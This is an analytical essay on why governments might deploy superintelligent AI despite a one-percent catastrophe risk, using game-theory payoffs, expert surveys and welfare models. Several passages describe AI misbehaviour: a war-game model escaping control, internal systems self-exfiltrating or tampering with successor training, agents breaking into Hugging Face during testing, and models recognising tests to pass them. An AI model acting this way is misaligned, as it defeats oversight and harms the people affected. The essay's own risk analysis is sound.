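# Why governments might deploy advanced AI despite a one-percent risk of catastrophe

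## What decision is at issue?

Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some are aiming for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans. Many researchers fear that people could lose control of such a system, with disastrous effects on all countries, including any that did not deploy it. A government able to deploy such a system has to weigh the risk of that catastrophe against the benefits of using the system and the harm it might suffer if a rival used one first. Much of the formal work on this choice comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

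In the simplest case, two governments each have a very powerful AI system ready to deploy. Each has taken the precautions it intends to take, and its advisers put the remaining chance of catastrophe, the residual risk, at about one percent. Neither is sure what the other will do. Each may wait or deploy unilaterally, which means putting the system into use without the agreement of others who share the risk. The one percent figure is illustrative and does not come from an official estimate. It represents a risk of irreparable loss that is small enough that an official might approve deployment.

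Players in a war game have faced a decision close to this one. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of the game, Intelligence Rising, played by twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which the moderator judged made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Nobody spent anything on safety research that turn. In the simulated year 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure that it was safe, and the model escaped control and killed everyone. This ending is not evidence about the real odds, because the game's designers believe that advanced AI is near and very dangerous, and they built that belief into the rules. The players' behaviour before the ending is more instructive, because they distrusted each other's intentions and kept racing until one team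 deployed a model despite its doubts about safety.

### Three outcomes and two fears

In the stylised case, deployment has three possible outcomes for each government. The government may deploy first and keep control of its system, which is a safe win. Its rival may deploy first and keep control instead. Or the first system deployed may escape control and ruin both countries. If nobody deploys, life goes on as before, and the other outcomes are judged against that baseline. V is the gain from a safe win, D is the loss from ruin, and p is the probability of ruin.

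Theorists differ most over the middle outcome, in which the rival wins safely. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the RAND Corporation, assigns the country that comes second a positive payoff, on the reasoning that it will adopt the technology once it exists. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) sets that payoff at roughly zero and describes a loss of sovereignty. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, sets it lower still, with the loser suffering exactly as much as the winner gains. One reader objected that a victorious rival would be unlikely to wipe out the losing side and might share many of its values.

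This ranking matters because the worse a government thinks its rival's victory would be, the more risk of catastrophe it will accept to prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials could revive the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Accepting a one-percent risk doesn't require so extreme a view. Suppose the only alternative to deploying were certain defeat with no risk of catastrophe. A government that simply weighed losses by their probability would then deploy if it judged defeat more than about a hundredth as bad as catastrophe, even if it placed no value on victory itself.

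The fear of falling behind is therefore understandable, and American officials have voiced it openly. According to TIME, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said in January 2025 that no American should accept a world in which China could outcompete the United States in AI. In the extreme case, such officials fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose terms on all others. This fear encourages preemption, or acting early because the rival would otherwise act first.

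War is a separate fear, and it could happen without anyone losing control of an AI system. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage might launch a preventive attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage lists preventive war and loss of control over an AI system as two different crises that fierce competition makes more likely. His example is a state that believes a rival's AI will soon neutralise its nuclear deterrent. James Fearon argues in the same volume that AGI could not do this to a well-prepared nuclear power. Karl Mueller replies there that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so even a mistaken fear can start a war. A government afraid of attack might hold its system back to avoid provoking one, or hurry to become too strong to attack.

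### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

Game theorists set out a choice like this in a table of payoffs, which are numbers that express how much each player values a result. When a result depends on chance, its payoff is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The payoffs below are only ranks, from 4 for the best result to 1 for the worst, and they already take the risk of catastrophe into account. The first number in each cell is Government A's payoff, and the second is Government B's.

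| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A deploys** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by deploying. If B deploys, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by deploying. Deploying is A's best response in both cases, and also B's, because the table is symmetrical. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The only equilibrium in this table is for both to deploy, which gives each player 2, although each would get 3 if both waited.

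That is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950. Albert Tucker later named it after a story about two suspects, questioned separately, who each gain by betraying the other.

The game changes if each government would rather see both sides wait than deploy alone, perhaps because it can do without the prize and does not want to risk the country for it. The 3s and the 4s in the table then swap places. Waiting becomes the best response to a rival that waits, while deploying remains the best response to one that deploys. There are now two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both deploy, and both governments prefer the first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together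 but only a rabbit alone. The outcome depends on trust, because waiting is each government's best choice if, and only if, it thinks the other is likely enough to wait.

The two games can look the same from outside, since in either one both governments may deploy even though each would have preferred that both wait, but the motives differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would deploy even if it knew that B would wait. In the trust game, a government deploys because it doubts that its rival will wait, and good evidence of the rival's restraint would change its mind. Which game the race to AGI resembles depends on V, D and p, and Abraham and colleagues find that it can resemble either.

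A table like this also simplifies a lot. In it, each government chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, while real governments decide repeatedly and watch each other as they do. Abraham and colleagues mention further complications, including private information and countries that value the same result differently.

### Who bears the risk

When a risk is private, the loss falls on whoever takes it. If a pharmaceutical company rushes a drug into trials and fails, it loses its investment, while a slower competitor loses nothing and learns what to avoid. Economists who study irreversible investments have long held that waiting is valuable in such cases if the outcomes are uncertain enough. Tan recalls one of their results, in which rivals all delay investing.

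A shared risk affects every party equally, whoever causes it. If A waits and B deploys, A's population faces the same one percent risk as B's, and A has no claim on the prize. Unlike the slower drug company, A can't protect itself from its rival's mistakes by waiting. Tan builds his analysis on this point and concludes that waiting has "effectively zero" value for the country in second place.

Tan's conclusion depends on the race being already under way, with each side assuming the other will continue. If B would hold back for as long as A does, then A's restraint protects A completely, because it keeps both systems out of use. Sharing the risk removes the benefit of waiting alone but not the benefit of waiting together, which it makes even more important to achieve.

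A government that causes a catastrophe suffers it too, unlike a factory owner who can leave the damage from pollution to people downstream. It still has a reason to take too much risk, because it may count only its own loss, D, and ignore its rival's equal loss, which brings the total for the two countries to 2D. How evenly the harm would fall is uncertain, and Abraham and colleagues allow that one country might shift more of it onto others. Many AI failures are not shared between countries in this way. When OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, an episode Brundage cites as a sign of corner-cutting, the problem affected the company and its customers.

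### When a system counts as deployed

A state can build a nuclear weapon and leave it in a silo, but people disagree about whether it could do the same with AGI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes a commentator, Hunter Ash, who says that on the view of those worried about safety, building such a system is the same act as "firing" it. The stylised case assumes that building and deploying are separate steps. In principle they are, because a trained model does nothing until someone runs it. In practice little time passes between them, and much of what makes a system dangerous can happen before the public hears of it.

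*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. It distinguishes this from development, when the tool is still being built and is not yet doing any work. Companies now routinely use their strongest models internally. GPT-4 was in internal use for about six months before its launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April. Even then, it gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners.

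Internal use can carry more risk than a public release. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and Kwon and Casper point out that an internal research system may be able to write to the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. A system with such permissions could copy itself out of the company or tamper with the training of its successors, two of the dangers that Delaney and colleagues want developers to report on. Even testing can affect people outside the company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Rendall and colleagues cite METR's investigation as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

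The relevant moment for the risk of ruin is therefore when an organisation puts a system to real work, with real permissions, whether or not anyone outside can use it. A government that used a superintelligent system inside a guarded data centre to design weapons or better AI would have deployed it. Lawmakers have only partly addressed internal use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most advanced AI, cover it explicitly, but Kwon and Casper note that neither defines the "extensive" internal use that requires a review of safeguards. It is still an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

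A public launch is visible through its users, reviews and press reports, but a regulator cannot count on seeing signs of internal use. A foreign government presumably sees even less, unless it has spies. In the stylised case, neither government can then be sure that the other is still waiting, and in a trust game that doubt may be enough to make either one deploy.

The formal studies model different decisions. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries choose how fast to develop AGI, and the faster path involves less attention to safety. The players in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* choose whether to build superintelligence at all. Tan's model is closest to the stylised case because its players choose when to deploy. A result about one of these choices may not apply to another. For example, a country could build AGI quickly but then test it for a year before deploying it.

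### The actors in late 2026

American and Chinese companies build these systems, and governments can speed up, permit or stop their work. Brundage expects companies to stay in the lead with growing state support, such as help with security, subsidies and faster approval of data centres, and expects governments to get most of their own advanced systems from those companies. State laws in California and New York require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but Delaney and colleagues observe that the laws set no minimum standard for the plan. The two governments also differ from each other more than the stylised case assumes. President Trump declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", whereas Rendall and colleagues see little in China's public words or conduct to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that the US government has not raced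 consistently either, since it has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Abraham and colleagues treat each country as a single player that steers its firms. This simplification is convenient but can mislead, because a government's decision to deploy might amount to no more than leaving a company alone.

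## What does a one-percent estimate mean, and what does it leave out?

Nobody has yet built a superintelligent system, so there are no past disasters to count when estimating the risk of deploying one. Advisers who put that risk at one percent must rely on expert opinion, tests of the system, and arguments about how it would behave in use. All of these can be wrong, and it matters whether the one percent already allows for that.

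### Surveys, forecasts and risk reports

The most quoted figures come from surveys of AI researchers. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them, and 1,321 answered a question about how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

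AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, asked again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median doubled to 10 percent and the mean rose to 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and the group thinks its sample contains too few people from the leading companies. Opinion may also have changed since then. In 2024, 34 percent wanted slower progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, though the two surveys may not be comparable.

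These survey estimates are higher than one percent, but they cover a broader risk. The survey question has no deadline, covers every AI system that anyone may ever build, and allows for deliberate misuse as well as loss of control. The one percent in the stylised case covers a single system, deployed after precautions. A researcher could put the risk from AI as a whole at 10 percent and the risk from a particular system at far less than one percent. The same researcher could also think that some other system would be extremely dangerous to deploy, but doubt that anyone will deploy it.

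The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, the mean answer was 50.5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that selection works the other way among AI researchers, because people who are optimistic about the field are more likely to join it. The definition of catastrophe matters too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, which is far less severe than ruin for every country.

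People often drop the conditions attached to individual forecasts when they repeat them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists several such forecasts. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent but named no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks 10 percent within a decade is not unreasonable. He also said that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

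Developers' risk reports on their own systems mostly describe the remaining danger with words such as "low" instead of numbers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites two such reports, which Anthropic issued in February and August 2026. Outside experts also use words. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. An official who wants to compare such a risk with the benefits of deployment has to supply the number, and one official might take "low" to mean one in a hundred while another takes it to mean one in a million.

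Theorists who need a number also have to go beyond the evidence. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that a state which races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They cite surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of disaster, and an older survey in which the estimated chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31 percent. They do not calculate the 15 percent from those figures, and they acknowledge that the studies face "significant model uncertainty".

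Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that such claims are scientific, because nobody can prove or disprove them (quoted in Scripps News, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to this kind of doubt by arguing that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested judgements, as NASA did before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded. It adds that a government can't avoid the choice by waiting for better numbers, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to use a rough estimate when nothing better exists, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell a one percent risk from a three percent risk.

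### The chance that the analysis is wrong

A risk calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show what happens when one drops that assumption. The full probability has two parts:

P(ruin) = P(ruin if sound) × P(sound) + P(ruin if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw. If it does, the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening. Multiplying these two chances gives a risk of one in a million. The overall risk is therefore about a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

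Ord and colleagues apply this to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. Physicists had a similar problem before the first nuclear test in 1945, when they asked whether it could ignite the atmosphere. One collider safety analysis put the yearly risk from an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3 percent. A Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a flaw in the argument for its safety. After they corrected it, the estimated risk was still tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of a risk below 10⁻⁴⁰ from a later collider, but nobody's arguments are reliable enough to support a number that small.

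The argument has less force for an estimate as large as one percent. Ord and colleagues say that the correction hardly matters when the calculated risk is moderately high, and might turn 10 percent into 10.001 percent. If both unknowns are one in a thousand, as they assume, one percent stays at one percent. The estimate changes only if the analysis is fairly likely to be flawed and the danger is much greater when it is.

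Both conditions are plausible for superintelligence, because nobody has experience of such a system. Suppose the risk is 1 percent if the analysis is sound and 20 percent if it is flawed, and there is a 10 percent chance that it is flawed. The formula then gives 0.9 × 1 percent plus 0.1 × 20 percent, or 2.9 percent, and more than two-thirds of that total comes from the possible flaw. The table shows how the total changes with the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one.

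| Chance that the analysis is flawed | Total if a flaw means 5% risk | Total if a flaw means 20% risk | Total if a flaw means 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 2.2% | 6.7% | 15.7% |

Flawed advisers may have overstated the risk rather than understated it, but a one-percent estimate can fall by at most one percentage point and could rise by much more. If there were a 10 percent chance that the advisers were wrong, and their errors were equally likely to mean no risk or a 20 percent risk, the total risk would still be 1.9 percent.

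Before applying the formula, a government would have to ask whether its advisers' one percent already includes the chance that they are wrong. If it does, applying the formula counts the same doubt twice. The survey answers presumably include that chance. A figure that engineers derive from a model of the system's safeguards probably doesn't, and Ord and colleagues point out that no argument can fully account for the chance that it is itself wrong.

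The chance of a flaw also depends on the circumstances of the work. Ord and colleagues describe expectation bias, the tendency to arrive at the answer one hoped for, and they think it likely in risk assessment. Advisers who know that their government fears losing a race have a reason to hope for a low number. Experts can also make serious errors when the stakes are high. When the United States tested the Castle Bravo bomb in 1954, its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

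### Tests that a model can recognise

Much of the evidence for a low estimate of an AI system's risk would come from tests, in which evaluators give the system opportunities to misbehave and see whether it takes them. The results are reassuring only if the system behaves the same way outside the test. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on its safety and capabilities, as evidence that the most advanced systems can often recognise a test. Such systems sometimes change their behaviour as a result.

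A safety test is less informative if some dangerous systems can recognise it and behave well until it is over. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems would escape control if a government deployed them, and a test catches 90 of those 100 and passes all 900 safe ones. Of the 910 systems that pass, 10 are dangerous, so the risk falls from 10 percent before the test to about 1.1 percent after a pass. Now suppose half of the dangerous systems recognise the test. All 50 of these pass, along with 5 of the other 50, so 55 of the 955 systems that pass are dangerous, and the risk after a pass is about 5.8 percent. Repeating the test could not bring the risk below about 5.3 percent, because the 50 systems that recognise it would keep passing.

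Nobody knows the real proportions. If a system can recognise a test, a clean result is weaker evidence of safety, and advisers who ignored this would report too low a risk. This ability does not show that the system is dangerous, because a safe system may have it too.

### How one percent compares with other limits

Regulators of other dangerous technologies use much smaller numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. For large airliners, American and European regulators want each type of failure that would destroy the aircraft to occur less than about once per billion flight hours.

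These limits apply to accidents that would not ruin every country. They are also rates, per year or per flight hour, while the one percent applies to a single decision. At the nuclear benchmark, a reactor would have to run for about a century to accumulate a one percent chance of core damage. For one type of aircraft failure, reaching one percent would take ten million flight hours, or more than 1,100 years of continuous flying.

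The one percent estimate can be compared more closely with a limit on risk per person. Khlaaf and West (2025) recall in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to 100 a year per million people. He chose this limit to match the risks people normally accept in daily life. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a one percent chance of it would mean an average of 10,000 deaths per million people, a hundred times Starr's annual limit. Spread over ten years of use, the risk would still be ten times too high. This comparison leaves out the risk to society of losing many people at once, which Starr distinguished from the risk to an individual.

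A government might reply that superintelligence would bring far greater benefits than nuclear power and deserves a looser limit. Khlaaf and West accept that a limit reflects a trade-off between risk and benefit, but insist that the public and its representatives should decide that trade-off. Starr thinks experts in a democracy should measure the risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and West say that no such decision has been made for AI, and that companies and some AI safety organisations have filled the gap with their own standards. They argue that these groups use the supposed arms race with China to justify weaker thresholds, which could leave the United States with unreliable military systems. The United States developed its nuclear limits during an actual arms race with the Soviet Union, so competition alone doesn't force a country to give them up.

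They are mostly concerned with military and government uses of current AI models, and they regard talk of existential risk as speculative. Their argument is therefore not evidence that one percent is the right figure for superintelligence. But it raises the possibility that fear of a rival changes how much risk officials call acceptable, as well as how they estimate it.

### Shared errors and separate ones

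Suppose the second government's advisers in the stylised case also put the risk at one percent. Whether their agreement should reassure anyone depends on how they reached it.

Both governments may need to know whether a common training method leaves a system controllable. If they rely on the same tests and arguments, an error in these could mislead both. With the earlier numbers, the chance that both are wrong is 10 percent, and the second opinion leaves the total risk at 2.9 percent. If each government does its own analysis and their possible errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong falls to 1 percent. The total risk then falls to about 1.2 percent, provided that one sound analysis is enough to establish the original one-percent risk estimate. Ord and colleagues recommend independent checks for this reason.

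Two governments benefit from making errors independently only if they compare their work. If each assesses its own system and acts on the result, the chance that at least one is relying on a flawed analysis is 19 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single government. Because they share the risk, the less cautious government may then decide the outcome for both.

The two governments would probably share many errors, because their experts read the same published research and face the same difficulty with systems that recognise tests. Asking AI systems for another opinion might not help either. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the median answer was 10 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than among the researchers. Kauk does not treat these answers as independent judgements, since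 the models probably echo their training data, including published polls. Chinese models gave only somewhat higher estimates than American ones. If officials in Washington and Beijing each consulted a domestic model, they could easily mistake the similar answers for independent confirmation.

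## Would a government with no rival accept a one-percent risk?

A government with no rival can take as long as it likes, because nobody else will deploy if it waits. Suppose it accepts one percent as its best estimate of the risk, with its advisers' possible errors already included. With V as the gain from a safe win, D as the loss from ruin and p as the chance of ruin, the average payoff from deploying, or its expected value, is:

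(1 − p)V − pD

If p is 0.01 and V is 1, this comes to 0.99 − 0.01D, which is positive as long as D is below 99. On this reasoning, the government should deploy if it thinks ruin is less than 99 times as bad as success is good. A higher risk lowers this break-even point. It falls to about 33 when p is 2.9 percent, the risk in the earlier example after correcting for possibly flawed advice.

### The value of waiting

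The government could also deploy later, after more safety work. Suppose a year of that work would halve the risk to 0.5 percent, and D is 20. Deploying now is worth 0.99 − 0.20, or 0.79. Deploying after the work is worth 0.995 − 0.10, or 0.895, before subtracting the loss from the delay. Waiting is better if that loss is less than 0.105, about a tenth of the prize. Before that subtraction, the gain from waiting equals the reduction in risk multiplied by V + D, because avoiding ruin also secures the prize.

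| D, as a multiple of the prize | Value of deploying now | Value after a year's work | Largest delay cost worth bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.895 | 0.105 |
| 99 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 150 | −0.51 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 250 | −1.51 | −0.255 | Better never to deploy |

If the prize is a lasting stream of benefits and the government discounts future benefits by 3 percent a year, a year's delay reduces the prize's value by about 3 percent. Waiting is then the better choice if D is more than about five. So a government can find a one percent risk acceptable and still have good reason to wait. Any social planner's threshold for deploying has to allow for this, including the one used as a benchmark in Tan's model of preemption.

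The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a year's work would halve the risk. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the gain with D at 20 would shrink to about 2 percent of the prize. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats this as the main unknown in any plan to slow down. In a scenario Gan builds from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a private forecasting group, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety could halve the danger in 2.9 months. But the same scenario has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed.

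Gan also distinguishes the danger of moving to a stronger system from the danger of continuing to use an existing one. A pause prevents only the first danger. The AI Futures Project's proposal would cap each company's risk at, for example, one percent a month. A company that stayed at that cap for a year would run a total risk of about 11 percent.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

An official still needs a way to decide whether D is nearer to 5 or to 500. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones derives D from what people would lose. He assumes that AI raises growth in consumption per person from 2 to 10 percent a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone when society adopts it. A planner who cares about total welfare should adopt it if welfare with AI, multiplied by the chance of survival, exceeds welfare without it. Death counts as zero, so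 D is the whole value of life without AI, and V is the improvement that AI brings. A one percent risk is then worth taking if AI would make life more than about one percent better.

Tenfold or hundredfold growth in consumption might improve life less than it seems, because extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty. The coefficient of risk aversion measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. When the coefficient is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are. When it is 2 or 3, wellbeing has a limit that no amount of consumption can exceed. Jones uses American figures that value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times a person's average annual consumption. The table gives the highest one-time risk his planner would accept.

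| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and life expectancy doubled to 200 years | Infinite consumption at once, normal lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

A cutoff of 4.9 percent means ruin is about 19 times as bad as the prize is good, and a cutoff of 1.9 percent means it is about 52 times as bad. Longer lives raise the cutoffs so much because they add years of life, which are what extinction takes away, whereas the benefit of extra consumption soon approaches the ceiling.

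The results are also sensitive to the assumed level of risk. In a simpler version of the model, AI carries a risk for every year of use instead of a single risk at the start. With risk aversion of 1 and a yearly risk of 1 percent, it is best to use the AI for 40 years, which brings a 55-fold rise in consumption and a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, it is best not to use the AI at all. Jones made up both rates to illustrate the trade-off, and an adviser could easily mistake a 2 percent risk for a 1 percent risk, or the reverse.

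All but one of the one-time cutoffs that Jones tabulates are at least one percent. The exception is 0.9 percent, for a planner with risk aversion of 3 who gives more weight to the future and expects infinite consumption but no increase in lifespan. These results give some support to the view that a careful government could accept a one percent risk. But his planner chooses between adopting now and never adopting, and Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until further work can no longer lower the risk. His cutoffs apply to the risk that remains at that point.

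A company with no competitor faces a similar choice at each step of development. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that such a company keeps advancing its technology as long as the next step would raise its future profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. The company would accept a one percent chance of losing everything for a step that raises those profits by 2 percent. In the model, it loses only its own profits in a disaster, so it gives no weight to other people's lives.

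### Lives lost by waiting

Delay also leads to more deaths if the system would have saved people who die before it arrives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument central to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares deployment to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

He counts only people alive now and assumes that they have an average of 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligent medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Deploying immediately would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 percent. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. With the 1,400-year life expectancy, ruin would take away 40 years and success would add 1,360, so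 D is only about 3 percent of V. For Jones's planner, with risk aversion of 2 and normal lifespans, D is 19 times V.

Bostrom then assumes that safety work reduces the risk over time. With a starting risk of one percent, he finds that launching immediately is best even if the work would remove 90 percent of the risk every year. Waiting is better only in his most extreme case, where the work removes 99 percent a year, and even then the best delay is less than two months. This is because people with 40 years left to live die at a rate of about 2.5 percent a year, while halving a one percent risk lowers it by only half a percentage point.

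If waiting a year cut the risk from 1 to 0.5 percent, it would save 40 million lives on average in a world of eight billion, but about 62 million people would die during that year. Counting only lives, the delay does more harm than good if the system's medicine would eventually have saved more than about two-thirds of those 62 million. Saving that many would require something close to a cure for ageing, which is speculative. The case for haste is much weaker without it.

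Bostrom favours waiting longer when the risk is higher. If it starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. He also expects safety work to speed up once researchers can study a finished system, so in many of his scenarios it is best to build AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. He warns that real pauses can go wrong, for example by producing rules that add burdens without reducing danger, or by becoming a permanent ban. He does not claim that his calculations settle what policy should be.

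Much depends on whose survival the decision-maker cares about. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk from AI against the other dangers humanity would face while waiting. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from AI by more than those dangers add. If they carried a 0.1 percent chance of extinction a year, a year's delay that cut AI risk by half a percentage point would easily be worthwhile. A person who cared only about his own survival might have a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year, so he would launch rather than wait for the half-point reduction. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors would accept even more.

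### Disputes over the price of extinction

Jones treats a one percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of one percent of the population, or 80 million people worldwide, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths, since nobody would be left to recover or remember. Jones accepts that this intuition could justify lower cutoffs, but it doesn't determine how much lower. An official who believes extinction is ten times as bad as the sum of the deaths will reach a different decision from one who believes it is twice as bad, and neither can prove the other wrong.

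The disagreement is greatest over people who are not yet born. If they count as much as the living, D may be vast, and in Jones's model the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the planner discounts the future less. The result reverses if AI lengthens lives, because future generations would benefit too. In one of Jones's examples, the acceptable risk then rises above 90 percent. Bostrom's conclusions depend on leaving future people out. His 2003 work, which he cites, showed that a planner who counts future people could do best by accepting even very long delays, if they made extinction less likely.

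A critic in an online discussion of Bostrom's paper predicted that people would cite its calculation to argue for accelerating AI development, even though it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the interests of existing people may be one part of a fuller moral view and are worth studying separately. That is a fair defence of the paper, but a government has to decide how much weight to give each part of that view.

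Governments put prices on smaller risks of death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million per life that American agencies use. At that value, avoiding a one percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000. Halving the risk would be worth $50,000 to each person.

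Jones assumes that AI will arrive regardless and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. In his main example, the risk is one percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. It is best to spend 15.8 percent of national output every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Adding one future generation the size of the present population raises the best level of spending to 29.5 percent. When he varies the assumptions at random, the best level averages 8.1 percent but is zero in a third of cases, usually because the risk is very small or the spending achieves little. Agencies set the $10 million figure for ordinary hazards, so applying it to the death of everyone at once is a large extrapolation.

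Expected value also leaves out consent. A heart patient chooses surgery for himself, while a government that deploys a superintelligent system chooses for people in other countries who have no vote there. Häggström uses himself as an example in *Full speed ahead*, a critical response to Bostrom. He is 58 and thinks his chance of reaching 65 depends heavily on the decisions of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. A defender of deployment could answer that people who will die without new medicine have not consented to delay either. But most people think exposing strangers to a new danger needs more justification than being slow to bring them a benefit.

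### National and global losses

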